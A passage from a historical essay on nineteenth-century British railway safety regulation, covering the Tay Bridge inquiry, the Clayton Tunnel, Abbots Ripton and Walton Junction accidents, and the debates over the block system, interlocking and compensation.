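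Hutchinson's tests could have revealed few of these faults. Heavy engines on a calm day load a bridge downwards, and the court found the columns strong enough for that. The bracing was also at its best when he saw it, because Bouch's inspector of ironwork had spent the previous two months tightening every loose joint. By October 1878, four months after the bridge opened, the man who looked after it, a bricklayer by trade, could hear ties rattling. He packed the loose joints with pieces of iron and did not tell Bouch.

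The speed limit was only a recommendation, and the company did not enforce it. A former provost (the equivalent of a mayor) of Dundee timed his trains through the high girders with a pocket watch and twice calculated a speed of about 42 miles an hour. He complained to the stationmaster three times, then began taking the ferry in the direction the trains ran fastest.

### Three commissioners, two reports

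Yolland and Barlow blamed nobody in their twelve-page report. Rothery wrote a separate 56-page report, in which he found Bouch "mainly to blame" for defects in the bridge's design, construction and maintenance. He also criticised the contractor for how it ran its foundry and the railway company for the speed of its trains.

Rothery said that his colleagues agreed with him about Bouch but thought it was not the court's business to say so. The Act did not mention fault. The Spectator's *The Tay Bridge Reports*, published that July, took Rothery's side. It argued that if a report condemned only a type of iron, contractors would go on using it and trust to luck. They would be much more careful if they expected a report to name the man who had knowingly used bad iron. Australia's investigators now work on the opposite principle and do not assign blame. By the time the Tay inquiry reached its engineering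 evidence, Bouch, the contractor and the railway had separate lawyers.

But the disagreement may have gone deeper than Rothery believed. When Bouch's solicitor asked Yolland and Barlow, they denied having agreed that Bouch was mainly to blame. Yolland had been less reticent in his report on Brockley Whins. *Court of Inquiry Findings* suggests that he and Barlow sympathised with Bouch as a fellow engineer, and that Yolland's 1869 letter was also a factor.

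Shiels argues that the letter made the inquiry unfair because Yolland was judging a matter on which he had given advice. Yolland did have a conflict of interest, but it probably did not distort the finding about the cause. He had answered a question about girders, and it was the piers that the court found unsound, not the girders. Rothery, who had no such letter to defend, reached the same conclusion about the bracing.

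The harm is easier to see in the question of Hutchinson's blame, which the court did not settle. Rothery asked whether the Board of Trade was at fault for letting the bridge open. He wrote that nobody could be justified in ignoring wind in future, and that Bouch remained responsible whether or not Hutchinson was also to blame. The Board then asked Hutchinson to comment on the findings, which he did on 12 July 1880. Three days later Joseph Chamberlain, the President of the Board, signed a statement supporting him, so the only verdict on the Board's inspection came from the Board itself. Until 2005, the body that approved new railway works in Britain also investigated accidents.

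The Board's approval also protected people outside the Board. Shiels (2013), in *Scots law and the Tay Bridge disaster of 1879*, points out that a recent safety certificate would have made it difficult to prosecute those responsible for the bridge. The Board invited Scotland's chief prosecutor to charge Bouch, but he refused, saying that Bouch had acted in good faith on the defective science of the day. A trial would also have required Yolland to testify.

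### The Board's defence

One of Hutchinson's critics, a Glasgow MP named Anderson, attacked him in the Commons on 8 July. According to Hansard, Anderson said the remark about high wind proved that Hutchinson had thought of the danger. But Anderson said Hutchinson had treated it as a point of scientific interest, when the Board had sent him there to protect the public.

The Board answered that its inspectors did not guarantee designs. An inspector had to check that a structure did not break the rules that practice and experience had proved necessary for safety. If he tried to impose rules that the profession had not accepted, he would be taking over a responsibility that Parliament had left with the engineer. The Board warned that a department that corrected and guaranteed designs would hold back enterprise and replace the engineer's real responsibility with the "unreal and delusive responsibility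 of a public office" (quoted in *Is Lawrence Lessig's concept of "code v law" anticipated by the development*). The Board used a similar argument against ordering companies to install safeguards on lines already open.

Torksey gives this defence some support. Simmons went beyond accepted rules there and nearly kept a sound bridge closed. The Board had too few officers to check every calculation in every new design. An engineer who expected it to might have checked his own work less carefully.

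Accepted rules are least useful when a design is new. Yolland and Barlow acknowledged in their report that British engineers had no agreed rule about wind on railway bridges, so an inspector who applied only accepted rules had none for the force that brought the bridge down. Rothery observed that French engineers allowed for a wind pressure of 55 pounds per square foot and American engineers for 50, but the Board's test did not require anyone in Britain to look for such figures.

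The Board said its inspectors followed the engineering profession on wind, but Bouch had written to Yolland so that he could follow the Board. Each could cite the other as the source of the rule, and neither had measured the wind in the Firth of Tay. Nobody outside the project checked the castings before they went into the piers, and no one was required to tell the Board when the spans were lengthened or the ties came loose.

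The two sides at Torksey had happened on a middle course between guaranteeing a new design and approving it without proof. Simmons named a load and a limit, and the company had to show that its bridge met them, first on paper and then by measurement. He did not have to design a box girder himself. Hutchinson could have asked Bouch for the same kind of proof about wind. The law did not make this easy, because the Board could postpone an opening only if the inspector reported danger, and Hutchinson merely lacked evidence about wind.

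Yolland and Barlow recommended that the Board arrange for a rule on wind pressure to be made, but Rothery thought engineers should settle it among themselves. The Board appointed a committee of five, including Yolland and Barlow. In 1881 the committee advised that railway bridges should withstand a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot, generally with a fourfold margin of safety. Barlow later designed the new Tay Bridge, which opened in 1887.

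Bouch had also designed an iron viaduct over the South Esk at Montrose, on a line that had not yet opened. In 1880 engineers tested it for 36 hours with standing and moving loads, which bent it badly out of shape. Yolland condemned it, and the company had to replace it before trains could use the line.

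## Clayton Tunnel, 1861, and the dispute over the block system

On lines already open, the inspectors could only argue for the block system, which they did in one accident report after another. In an 1856 report to the Board of Trade, Captain Tyler called the usual time intervals "inadequate to secure the public safety" in cases like the one he was investigating. Five years later, most of the main line between London and Brighton still depended on a rule that trains be kept five minutes apart.

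### Three trains in seven minutes

Clayton Tunnel is about a mile and a quarter long and begins five miles from Brighton. The London, Brighton and South Coast Railway worked it by telegraph as a single block section, with a signalman at each end who had a bell and a one-needle instrument. Between Brighton and the tunnel, where curves and cuttings sometimes limited the view ahead to a quarter of a mile, the company kept trains apart by time intervals.

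On Sunday 25 August 1861 two excursion trains were running late. Tyler worked out their departure times from the evidence of guards, drivers and signalmen, which contradicted the station master's watch. *1861 Clayton Tunnel* reproduces his report and adds a modern account of the accident.

| Train | Due to leave Brighton | Left | Carriages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth excursion | 8.05 | 8.28 | 16 |
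| Brighton excursion | 8.15 | 8.30 or 8.31 | 17 |
| Ordinary train | 8.30 | about 8.35 | 12 |

The trains reached the tunnel at nearly the same intervals. Killick, the signalman at the south end, had a signal 300 yards in front of his hut. He turned a wheel to set it to "all right", and each passing train was meant to return it to danger by pressing a treadle beside the rail, which released weights. When the Portsmouth excursion passed, the signal stayed at "all right". Killick telegraphed "train in" to Brown at the north end but did not set the signal to danger by hand, perhaps because he had not noticed the failure.

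At 25 to 30 miles an hour, a train took two and a half to three minutes to get through the tunnel. The Brighton excursion was only about three minutes behind, and it arrived before Brown had reported the tunnel clear. Its driver, Scott, saw the signal at "all right" and kept his steam on. Killick came out waving a red flag when the train was 150 yards away by his account, or only a few yards by the crew's. Scott shut off steam as he entered the tunnel, at about the same time as the signal finally went to danger.

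Brown telegraphed that the Portsmouth excursion was out of the tunnel. Killick said he sent "train in" for the Brighton excursion at once and went to the tunnel mouth with a white flag, to tell its guard that the train could go on. But Scott had obeyed the red flag and stopped inside. The company's regulations required him to stay where he was and send his guard back. Instead he began to reverse towards the entrance.

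The ordinary train was about four minutes behind the Brighton excursion, and the signal would have stopped it. Killick asked Brown whether the train was out, meaning the Brighton excursion. Brown thought he meant the Portsmouth excursion and answered yes. Killick turned the signal to "all right" and held out a white flag, and the driver of the ordinary train, Gregory, drove into the tunnel at about 25 miles an hour. He saw two red tail lamps and had time for little more than shutting off steam and putting his engine into reverse.

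The trains collided about 200 yards inside the tunnel. Gregory's engine climbed onto the last carriages of the excursion train, and its funnel broke off against the roof, 24 feet above the rails. Of the 589 passengers on the two trains, 23 died and 176 were injured.

Brown said Killick's question reached him only after the collision. Tyler thought this unlikely. Brown admitted giving the wrong answer, and without that answer Killick had no apparent reason to clear his signal.

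### What Tyler blamed

The collision happened on the only stretch near Brighton that had a telegraph. Tyler knew that people would hold this against the telegraph, and much of his report explains why it failed.

Part of the trouble was that trains on the open line were separated only by time intervals. They reached Killick's hut without warning, about as fast as the tunnel could clear. In about seven minutes he had to notice a failed signal, flag down one train, exchange messages about two and decide whether to admit another. Under the block system, the ordinary train could not have left Brighton until a signalman farther on had reported that the excursion had passed him, so a muddled question would have caused a delay rather than a collision. Instead, the ordinary train was already at the tunnel, and only Killick's signal was keeping it out.

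The telegraph was also badly arranged. One needle served both tracks, so it could not be left pointing to a message about either. It returned to vertical after each message, and the signalmen had to remember which trains were in the tunnel. Tyler wanted a separate needle for each track. When told that a train was coming, the man at the far end would pin the needle to "line blocked" until the train came out. Brown could then have read the answer from the needle when Killick asked his question. A third needle would carry conversation, so that the other two were used only for safety signals.

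Tyler also wanted signalmen to write down every message and its time, but this was a weaker protection than he suggested. After the Lewisham collision of 1857, investigators found that one signalman's book included a "line clear" message that the next signal box had never sent.

Tyler ranked the company's system as the principal cause. He put the mistakes of Brown and Killick second, because the system had made them likely. The failed signal and Scott's reversing ranked lower. The two signalmen had begun a 24-hour Sunday shift, which they had arranged between themselves to get a full day off. Tyler condemned the arrangement but noted that they had only just come on duty.

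The Spectator blamed the "wholly unjustifiable recklessness" with which the company fitted excursions between its regular trains. The inquest jury blamed the assistant stationmaster, Charles Legg, for sending the trains off too close together, and he faced a manslaughter charge that failed at Lewes Assizes. Legg had broken the five-minute rule, but so had others. A signalman in the station yard told Tyler that he no longer expected more than three minutes between trains, while the traffic manager believed that his staff were keeping to five. A longer interval would not have guaranteed safety either. Tyler pointed out that the goods train that killed 15 people at Straffan in 1853 had been running half an hour behind the train it hit.

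### The recommendation and the reply

Tyler recommended using the telegraph to keep an interval of space between trains from Brighton to Hassock's Gate, the station beyond the tunnel. The company already used the block system on about 20 miles between London and Reigate, which it shared with the South Eastern Railway. The other 33 miles to Brighton had no such system except in the tunnel. Tyler thought one telegraph post between Brighton and Hassock's Gate would probably be enough, and that the company could staff the new arrangement by moving the two tunnel signalmen. He had "no doubt" that it would do something of this sort after such a "frightful lesson".

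According to the modern account in *1861 Clayton Tunnel*, the company did nothing at the time. It argued that better mechanical safeguards would defeat their own purpose by making the men less alert, and that the failure of such a safeguard had caused this accident. The account cites no letter or minute for the company's reply, but other railway managers made the same argument for years.

The company did later adopt the block system. *Historical Sketch*, a chapter from Langdon's 1877 book on electricity in railway working, mentions that the Brighton line had used one design of block instrument for some time and had since replaced it with another.

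### Testing the companies' objections

Companies said that the block system would not let them run enough trains, which was true where the sections were long. The smallest possible gap between trains is the time a train takes to run through the longest section. At 30 miles an hour, that is four minutes for a two-mile section and eight minutes for a four-mile one. Tyler wanted his telegraph post a little nearer to Brighton than the tunnel. If it had stood four miles from Brighton, trains could have left the station no more than once every eight minutes, compared with every five under the company's rule, so the cheap version of his plan would have reduced capacity somewhat.

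But the timetable for that Sunday left gaps of ten and fifteen minutes between the trains, so it would have met an eight-minute minimum. The trains ran closer together only because they were late. If the Portsmouth excursion had still left at 8.28, the Brighton excursion could have followed at 8.36 and the ordinary train at 8.44, about nine minutes later than it actually left.

Shorter block sections allowed trains to run closer together. By the late 1870s the Metropolitan Railway in London, which used block instruments, was running trains an average of three and a third minutes apart. On lines that busy, the block system let companies run more trains on their existing tracks, and some would otherwise have had to lay more.

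But shorter sections required more signalmen, and the companies also objected to the cost. This objection was reasonable in the 1840s. *Historical Sketch* describes the first practical use of the system, between Norwich and Yarmouth in 1844, on a line divided into five sections. Every station had instruments showing the state of every section, so everyone could follow a train along the whole route. With five sets of equipment at each of five stations, the system was about 25 times as expensive as the single-wire systems of the 1870s. Signalmen needed to know only about the sections on either side of them, and the price fell once engineers designed for that. Signalmen also found the instruments strange and were nervous of them, so in 1862 William Preece built his as a miniature signal worked by a miniature lever.

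The remaining objection was the cost of signalmen's wages. The engineer John Wolfe Barry warned that if a company took every known precaution regardless of cost, "it may not pay to work a railway at all". This was a fair objection for a branch line with a few trains a day, but a poor one between Brighton and Hassock's Gate, where Tyler's plan needed no extra signalmen.

The argument about vigilance is harder to dismiss, because Tyler accepted part of it. He had never recommended self-acting signals like Killick's for general use because, he wrote, they worked so reliably that men might not be ready to act when one failed. Killick's behaviour fits that fear quite well. The block system was different because the signalman still had to watch each train go by, exchange messages about it and work his own signals.

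Tyler returned to the question in his annual reports for 1872 and 1873. He accepted that some men might rely too much on new equipment, but said experience showed the risk to be much greater without it. The worst negligence occurred where men had to take risks every day to get their work done. They stopped noticing the danger, and managers found it harder to make them obey any rule. The staff at the Brighton station yard, for example, had no block system to rely on, yet they had let the five-minute interval shrink to three. Managers had also used the vigilance argument against giving engine drivers shelter from the weather, reasoning that a comfortable driver would fall asleep.

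In 1873 a parliamentary select committee raised a different objection, to compulsion itself. It feared that if the law required certain safeguards, companies "might rest content with fulfilling the requirements of the law" and spend less on other improvements. *Is Lawrence Lessig's concept of "code v law" anticipated by the development* points out that this assumed market and social pressure would make companies improve safety instead.

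### How far the block system spread

Pressure of that kind helped spread the block system, but slowly and unevenly. The London and North Western Railway adopted a cheaper block instrument in 1853 or 1854. In 1861 the system covered about 20 of the 53 miles between London and Brighton. By 1874, according to *On the Fixed Signals of Railways*, the main English railways had adopted both the block system and interlocking on the busiest parts of their lines. Yet Langdon wrote in 1877 that companies still used time intervals "to a large extent". Between 1870 and 1878 the inspectors investigated 86 rear-end collisions.

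Parliament first used a kind of publicity to press companies to adopt the block system. The *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, & C.) 1873*, in the Irish Statute Book, made them report how many miles they worked by the system in its strict, or "absolute", form. The return had a separate column for lines that used the telegraph in some other way, so a company could not report any use of the telegraph as block working. Sixteen years later Parliament gave the Board of Trade power to order companies to adopt the system. According to Hansard, a minister told the Commons in 1892 that the later Act did not itself require any company to do so.

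### Abbots Ripton, 1876

The Great Northern Railway adopted the block system willingly. By 1876 its main line had block sections about two miles long near Abbots Ripton, north of Huntingdon, and a reputation as a model of safe working.

Its signals were arms on posts, and signalmen normally left them at clear between trains. A wire held the arm down in a slot in the post. To show danger, the signalman slackened the wire and a counterweight raised the arm, which also brought a red glass in front of a lamp. On the evening of 21 January 1876, snow froze onto the arms and wires and weighed them down. Signalmen put their levers to danger, but the arms did not rise far enough and the lamps kept showing white, which then meant clear. The blizzard also hid the signals from the signalmen, who could see them in good weather.

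At 6.21 the signalman at Holme tried to stop a late-running coal train so that the express from Edinburgh could overtake it, but the coal train went straight past. He told his stationmaster that it had disobeyed the signals, a reasonable guess since he could see only his own lever. As a result, the first sign of a widespread equipment fault was treated as a driver's misconduct.

The coal train was backing into a siding at Abbots Ripton at 6.44 when the express hit it at 40 to 45 miles an hour. The express driver had seen "nothing but white lights all the way from Peterboro". Wreckage fell across the other track. The Abbots Ripton signalman, badly shaken, spent eight minutes trying to telegraph Huntingdon for help before he sent the next signal box the bell code for an obstruction. An express for Leeds had passed that box seconds earlier. The Leeds train ran into the wreckage, and this second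 collision probably caused most of the 13 deaths. In all, 59 people were injured.

Opponents of the block system could find some support here for the vigilance argument. The express from Edinburgh did not slow for the blizzard. The signalman at Wood Walton, the last box before Abbots Ripton, had put his levers to danger but had not also used a hand lamp or detonators, small charges that explode under a train's wheels as a warning. When he did show a red hand lamp to the next express, from Manchester, it stopped, although the fixed signals still showed clear.

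The inquest jury concluded that the block system had "proved ineffective in a case of emergency". The official court of inquiry, which reported 33 days after the accident, said that this conclusion came from "a confusion of ideas". The signalmen had known where the trains were and had tried to stop them, but the signals had not worked, and no way of running a railway could succeed without working signals. If the jury's view had prevailed, any company still using time intervals could have cited 13 deaths on the Great Northern as a reason to keep them. Experienced railwaymen also told the court that snow was a known cause of trouble with signals. Tyler had made the case for the block system in his inquiry at Clayton, and this inquiry showed that the system depended on reliable signals.

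### Signals that fail at danger

At Clayton, too, a signal that should have gone to danger had stayed at clear. In 1861 Tyler treated this as a minor cause and a maintenance problem, and said that staff should have taken more care over oiling and repair.

Tyler's suggestion about the telegraph came much closer to the later solution. A sign painter who had once been a signalman in the tunnel proposed running a bell wire through it, so that anyone on a stranded train could pull the wire and warn both ends. Tyler objected that equipment used so rarely might be broken when it was needed. He preferred to put the ordinary telegraph wires within reach, with weak links that a person could snap. The needles would then drop to the vertical, which was neither "clear" nor "blocked", and the signalmen would know that something was wrong. Because the men used those wires all day, any fault would immediately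 appear as a warning.

In *Signalling and the 1876 Abbotts Ripton Accident*, a discussion on a railway history forum, StevieG describes how the same idea came to be applied to signals. The Great Northern had treated a section as open once a train had left it, and its signalmen cleared their signals for the next train, however far off it was. After the accident, a section counted as closed until one signalman had offered a train and the next had accepted it, so signals spent most of their time at danger. If snow jammed a signal in that position, it delayed a train that could safely have gone on but did not cause deaths.

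That alone was not enough, because a signalman still had to clear the signal for each train, and it could stick before he put it back. The Great Northern responded by adopting the somersault signal throughout its system. Its arm turned on a bracket beside the post, so there was no slot to fill with snow. The arm pivoted at the middle of its length, so snow lying along it pressed down about equally on both sides and could not overpower the counterweight. StevieG adds that the pivot was also slightly above the arm's centre line, so if the operating rod came off, the arm swung back to danger under its own weight.

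Engineers now call a design fail-safe if a fault leaves it in its safe state, and they call a dangerous fault like the one at Abbots Ripton a wrong-side failure. In a modern signal circuit, the signal shows green only when current reaches an electrical switch called a relay, so a broken wire or a flat battery turns the signal red. A stray wire touching the circuit can still feed the relay and produce a false green. Engineers guard against that with good insulation, and sometimes by switching both sides of the circuit, so that two stray wires would be needed to cause the fault.

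## Walton Junction, 1862 and 1867, and the dispute over interlocking

In 1862, a year after the Clayton Tunnel collision, Captain Tyler reported on a fatal collision at Walton Junction, just south of Warrington. A line to Chester branched off the London and North Western Railway's main line there. Tyler recommended interlocking the points and signals, but the company left the junction as it was.

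On 29 June 1867 a coal train was moving off the main line onto the Chester line as a passenger train from Liverpool to London approached, ten minutes late and carrying about 300 people. The driver saw the coal train but did not slow down, because he expected the line to be clear by the time he arrived. The signalman, John Rowson, had not set the points back for the main line, so the passenger train followed the coal train onto the Chester line and ran into the back of it. Five people died at the scene and three died later.

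Interlocking would have kept the main-line signal at danger until Rowson had moved the points back. Colonel Yolland, who investigated, pointed out that the collision could then have happened only if the driver had ignored a signal. He apparently said so at the inquest, before finishing his report. By 18 July an MP was quoting him in the Commons and asking whether the government would change the law.

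The inquest jury blamed Rowson's neglect of duty for the deaths. It also recommended a new system of signals and points to the company. Rowson, who had thirty years' service, faced trial for manslaughter.

### Yolland's argument

In his report, Yolland doubted that there was any use in continuing inquiries like his, and said nobody could cite a stronger example of their "inutility" than Walton Junction. He wrote that the Board of Trade could not order a company to act on an inspector's findings, and that nobody at Walton Junction was answerable for the "complete neglect" of Tyler's recommendations. The only person who faced any penalty was a signalman who had believed he was doing his duty. Spending a small sum on the junction would have made his mistake impossible and saved the company a very large sum in compensation.

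He judged the inquiries too harshly. Without Tyler's report of 1862, nobody could have shown that the company had known about the danger for five years. But that evidence did not help Rowson or lead to charges against any director.

If, as Yolland said, the safeguard was cheap and an accident was expensive, the company already had a good commercial reason to take Tyler's advice. Yolland had suggested why a company might still not act in an 1864 report to the Board of Trade about time-interval working. He had learned that even the royal train to the Ascot races had followed another train by only four minutes. On the way back, the gap behind it had shrunk from five minutes to three within eight miles. He thought companies treated such risks commercially, and would rather face possible compensation than pay the certain cost of changing their system. If they would not change voluntarily, he wrote,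 Parliament should compel them.

The same reasoning applies to junctions. After a collision, a company could see that one interlocking frame would have paid for itself many times over. Before the collision, the company had many junctions, most of which would never have a serious accident, and equipping each one had a definite price.

### The case for leaving companies responsible

Stephen Cave, the minister who answered the question in July 1867, doubted that compulsion would make passengers safer. According to Hansard, he said it would shift responsibility from the company to the government, and that a Royal Commission had recommended leaving it with the companies. He added that a company which deliberately neglected an inspector's recommendation made its responsibility much more serious if an accident followed. He said a jury could hardly overlook such neglect, and might one day return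 a verdict of manslaughter against the managers as well as their employee.

On this view, a recommendation has some legal force even though nobody can enforce it, because the company can no longer claim that it did not know. The 1911 Encyclopaedia Britannica still gave a similar account, in which a company could reject an inspector's suggestions, but at its own risk.

The Warrington jury was a fair test of Cave's theory, and the result counts against it. Although the jurors had apparently heard from Yolland that the company had ignored advice that would have prevented the collision, they blamed Rowson for the deaths and made only a mild suggestion to the company.

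Tyler agreed with the government, even though the company had ignored his own advice. He thought responsibility for passengers' safety was clear as long as it lay with the companies alone, and that giving the Board power over them would blur it. But he and Yolland agreed that interlocking was the remedy. In 1872, after a collision at Kirtlebridge on the Caledonian Railway killed 11 people, Tyler wrote that stationmasters, signalmen and porters were bound to make mistakes, and that interlocking could make those mistakes impossible or harmless. It was also one of ten safety measures he recommended repeatedly, according to the Friends of the National Railway Museum's *The redoubtable Captain Tyler*.

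Some railwaymen said openly that orders from the Board would relieve them of responsibility. Hansard's *Railway accidents resolution*, the record of an 1873 Commons debate, includes the evidence of a director named Laing. He told a committee that he would be very glad of an authoritative decision from the Board, because he would feel free from responsibility if he obeyed it. Lea, the MP for Kidderminster, extended the argument to compensation. He thought it unjust to impose rules on the companies and still make them pay £300,000 or £400,000 a year to injured passengers and bereaved families. If Parliament agreed with him, imposing rules would remove the financial pressure that compensation already put on the companies.

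The select committee of 1873, citing an 1870 report, wanted improvements to come from railway managers. It feared that companies would do no more than the law required. That fear was reasonable for interlocking, which was new and whose designs were still changing. An 1862 law that required one kind of locking frame might have kept companies buying it after engineers had produced a better one.

In 1874, according to Hansard, Lord Salisbury, the future prime minister, told the Lords that a manager forced to install a safeguard would have an interest in its failing, since that would prove the government wrong. A clever manager, he said, could make it fail. He therefore feared mild, partial interference more than much greater control by Parliament.

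The Board already refused to let a new line open without interlocking, which was a difficulty for all these arguments. Sir Henry Selwin-Ibbetson, the MP who had taken up the Brockley Whins case, pointed this out in the 1873 debate. He wanted the Board to have the same power over old lines, for use where it found interlocking necessary, and said this would give the government no more responsibility than it already had.

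James Allport, manager of the Midland Railway, told a Commons committee in 1870 that he entirely disagreed with the inspectors about interlocking. His company had resisted it, but gave in because the Board would not let a line open otherwise. By 1873 the Midland was going beyond the legal minimum by extending the block system over its existing main lines. This is only one company, but it did the opposite of what the select committee feared.

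The evidence on blurred responsibility supports Selwin-Ibbetson less well. After an accident at Nuneaton, the railway company's chairman told his shareholders that the Board of Trade was as responsible for accidents as the companies were, because it insisted on expensive signals and other works. He said this even though companies were not compelled to install such works on old lines. The Board's power over new lines had already given companies an excuse, so refusing to extend it to old lines did not keep responsibility as clear as Tyler hoped.

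### Two bills and a compulsory return

Selwin-Ibbetson had tried to legislate in 1871 with a bill that Hansard lists for second reading that March. Chichester Fortescue, the President of the Board of Trade, objected that interference by a government department would separate responsibility from power. The Act Parliament passed that August strengthened the inquiries but left the companies free to ignore them.

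In 1873 Lord Buckhurst proposed a bill that would have required the block system and interlocking on new railways immediately, and on every railway from 1 January 1878. He told the Lords, according to Hansard, that the Board had sent companies circulars recommending the block system in 1854, 1868 and 1869. The companies still used it on about 4,500 of their 15,000 miles, and were installing it on only 187 more.

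Lord Cowper replied that the mileage was misleading, because companies had started with their most crowded lines. Lord Houghton objected to imposing the system where only two or three trains ran each day. These were good reasons to allow exceptions, but they did not justify leaving a busy junction on a wealthy company's main line unchanged. Tyler had written in his report for 1871 that the richest and most powerful companies were "just those" that had neglected the known safeguards too much, often where their traffic was heaviest.

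The Lords sent the bill to a select committee under the Duke of Somerset. The committee advised against taking it further that session because the companies were making "great exertions" to extend both systems. It also recommended that the Board collect enough information for the inspectors to report each year on progress across all passenger lines. Parliament could then decide whether to require companies to move faster, and the companies knew it would consider their progress when deciding.

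Parliament passed the Act requiring signalling returns in the same year. Until then, anyone who wanted national figures had to request them specially. Hansard records that Buckhurst did so in May 1872, when he moved for returns on the block system. Members could now compare companies and follow each one over time. However, the companies supplied the figures themselves, and an inspector was still needed to identify which of the remaining junctions were likely to have a fatal accident, because this could not be determined from a count of equipment.

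Companies could evade a general appeal more easily than a request for numbers. In November 1873 the Board sent them a circular about accidents and unpunctual trains, urging them to adopt proven safeguards without undue delay. The Duke of Richmond told the Lords the following April that every company had replied that the circular could not apply to it. Lord Carlingford, who as Chichester Fortescue had been responsible for the circular, was more generous, saying that almost all had promised further efforts. The Board could not learn from either kind of reply how many junctions a company had interlocked.

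### Whether compensation was incentive enough

Injured passengers could sue, which the railway companies intensely disliked. Hansard records that in April 1870 an MP seeking an inquiry into the law of compensation told the Commons about a passenger who had paid a fare of three halfpence and received more than £2,000. The Spectator's *Compensation for Railway Accidents*, published that July, reported that the companies wanted Parliament to limit their liability to a fixed sum, however severe the injury. The committee that examined the question recommended some changes, but not everything the companies wanted. In February 1871, according to Hansard, Fortescue said he was not prepared to introduce a bill to carry out the committee's proposals.

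The companies' campaign to pay less compensation is good evidence that the payments hurt them. It also weakens their case against compulsion, because their argument for keeping responsibility depended on their bearing the full consequences of their decisions.

Selwin-Ibbetson tried to show that safety measures would save the railway companies money. In five years they had paid £2,348,568 for injuries to passengers and damage to goods. He compared six companies that had not generally adopted the block system and interlocking with five that had made wide use of the block system. In 1871 the first group paid £312,512 and the second £22,720. But he did not adjust for the first group having almost four times as many miles of railway. With that adjustment, the second group still paid less, though much less consistently.

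| Compensation per mile of railway | 1870 | 1871 |
|---|---|---|
| Six companies with less block working | £48 | £50 |
| Five companies with more block working | £35 | £14 |

Much of a gap that grows from £13 to £36 in one year is probably due to chance, since one bad collision could sharply raise a company's bill. The six companies may also have had heavier or faster traffic on each mile.

He then compared the cost of the block system with compensation on two railways, allowing 5% a year for interest on the installation cost.

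| | Midland | Great Northern |
|---|---|---|
| Further cost of installation | £66,000 | £44,000 |
| Interest on that sum, per year | £3,300 | £2,200 |
| Running cost, per year | £55,550 | £17,724 |
| Total cost, per year | £58,850 | £19,924 |
| Compensation paid in 1871 | £46,670 | £24,190 |

On these figures the Great Northern would gain about £4,300 a year and the Midland would lose about £12,200. But the comparison assumes that the block system would have prevented every claim, including those for broken axles, bad track and damaged goods. For the Great Northern to break even, the block system would have had to prevent more than four-fifths of its claims. The inspectors blamed the lack of the block system for only about a quarter of the accidents they investigated in 1872. Collisions injured more people than other accidents, so the saving was probably larger than a quarter, but it is unlikely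 to have reached four-fifths.

So a company that cared only about money could reasonably have refused the block system, which is roughly what Yolland had accused the companies of doing in 1864. The financial case for interlocking was probably stronger. A junction already had a signalman, and the inspectors blamed the lack of interlocking for 60 accidents in 1870, 53 in 1871 and 42 in 1872. But Selwin-Ibbetson gave no comparable costs for interlocking, and Yolland's "small sum" at Walton Junction was not an estimate for a whole railway.

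Compensation also left out many of the people at risk, because injured railway workers usually had no claim against their employer. Selwin-Ibbetson wanted to give them one, expecting that the extra cost would drive directors to adopt the safeguards in their own interest. Houghton, who spoke warmly for the directors, told the Lords in 1874 that companies would be just as careful about passengers' safety if they owed no compensation. If he was right, the financial risk on which Cave had relied in 1867 did very little to make companies more careful.

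### How far interlocking spread without compulsion

According to secondhand figures, companies had interlocked about 40% of connections (the places where tracks join) by 1873, 56% by 1880 and 90% by 1889. The returns under the 1873 Act are the proper check on these percentages. Unchecked, they can support a claim about the general trend, but not one that depends on a difference of a few percentage points. The 40% figure is at least consistent with reports from the early 1870s, in which inspectors still blamed dozens of accidents a year on missing interlocking.

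Tyler's side could point out that companies had interlocked nine connections in ten before any law required it on existing lines, though Yolland's side could answer that this took 27 years from Tyler's report on Walton Junction. Buckhurst's bill would have required interlocking everywhere from the start of 1878, yet in 1880 some 44% of connections still lacked it. Some companies would no doubt have missed the deadline or won exemptions, but compulsion would probably have protected many junctions several years earlier.

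The companies must have converted or removed most of their old connections, because new lines, where the Board insisted on interlocking, cannot account for the whole rise. Suppose there were 100 connections in 1873, of which 40 had interlocking, and the companies never touched the other 60. If every connection they added was interlocked, they would have needed a total of 136 to reach 56% by 1880 and 600 to reach 90% by 1889. The first total is high but not absurd, but the railways did not grow sixfold in sixteen years. Even if the total had risen by half, to 150, reaching 90% would have meant that no more than 15 of the original 60 remained without interlocking.

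The conversions were not necessarily all voluntary. Companies had to enlarge their stations and sidings to handle fast-growing traffic, and since 1871 the Board had been able to insist on interlocking whenever this work included a new junction or station. The percentages do not separate junctions that companies improved because they accepted the inspectors' advice from those they had to rebuild anyway.

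Inspectors' reports sometimes got quick results, as at Brockley Whins. Clayton Tunnel may be another example. In a railway forum thread started by 1165Valour (2018), one contributor says that the Brighton company objected to Tyler's advice at first, but agreed two months later to give the block system "a fair trial". He cites no document, and according to another account, the company did nothing at the time. Elsewhere, inspectors' advice led to long correspondence. In July 1875, according to Hansard, the President of the Board of Trade told the Commons that Tyler had recommended interlocking at a level crossing in Bedford where the signalling arrangements dated from the opening of the railway. The Board was still in communication with the two companies concerned, one of them the London and North Western.

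*Railroad Accidents*, a book of the period, argues that each disaster made travel safer worldwide, because public opinion and the courts held companies strictly responsible and inventors looked for remedies. Walton Junction is a clear exception, since the first fatal collision there did not lead to changes even at the junction itself.

Public argument may have worked by helping people inside the companies. Selwin-Ibbetson said that after the 1871 debate, one or two directors told him it had strengthened those who had been urging their boards to adopt the safeguards but losing because of the expense. He had an obvious interest in repeating this, but it is believable. A director who had lost the argument over cost could now say that Parliament was watching, and he would also have had figures from the returns to cite.

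Company leaders' remarks about the inspectors were a poor guide to what their companies did. Sir Edward Watkin told shareholders of the South Eastern Railway that the inspectors were military engineers who had "never earned a shilling" in commerce, and he called their interference insolent. Yet the South Eastern had used interlocking for many years, and Buckhurst cited the company's experience as proof that the system worked.

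Interlocking may also have spread because locking frames became cheaper as makers gained experience, as block instruments had. The timing is consistent with this, since the interlocked share rose by a little over two percentage points a year between 1873 and 1880, and by nearly four a year between 1880 and 1889. If the new returns had embarrassed companies into acting, the effect should have appeared in the first period, although large works take time to plan and pay for. Companies faced the possibility of legislation in both periods, so the spread of interlocking before 1889 does not show what they would have done if Parliament had promised never to compel them.

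The national percentages also count every connection equally. A company could raise its share by interlocking quiet country sidings while leaving a dangerous main-line junction untouched. If Cowper was right that companies dealt with their busiest lines first, the remaining 10% of connections in 1889 carried much less than a tenth of the traffic. But Tyler had found the worst neglect on some of the busiest lines in 1871, and a national percentage cannot show whether the companies had since corrected this.

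## Armagh, 1889, and the law on continuous brakes

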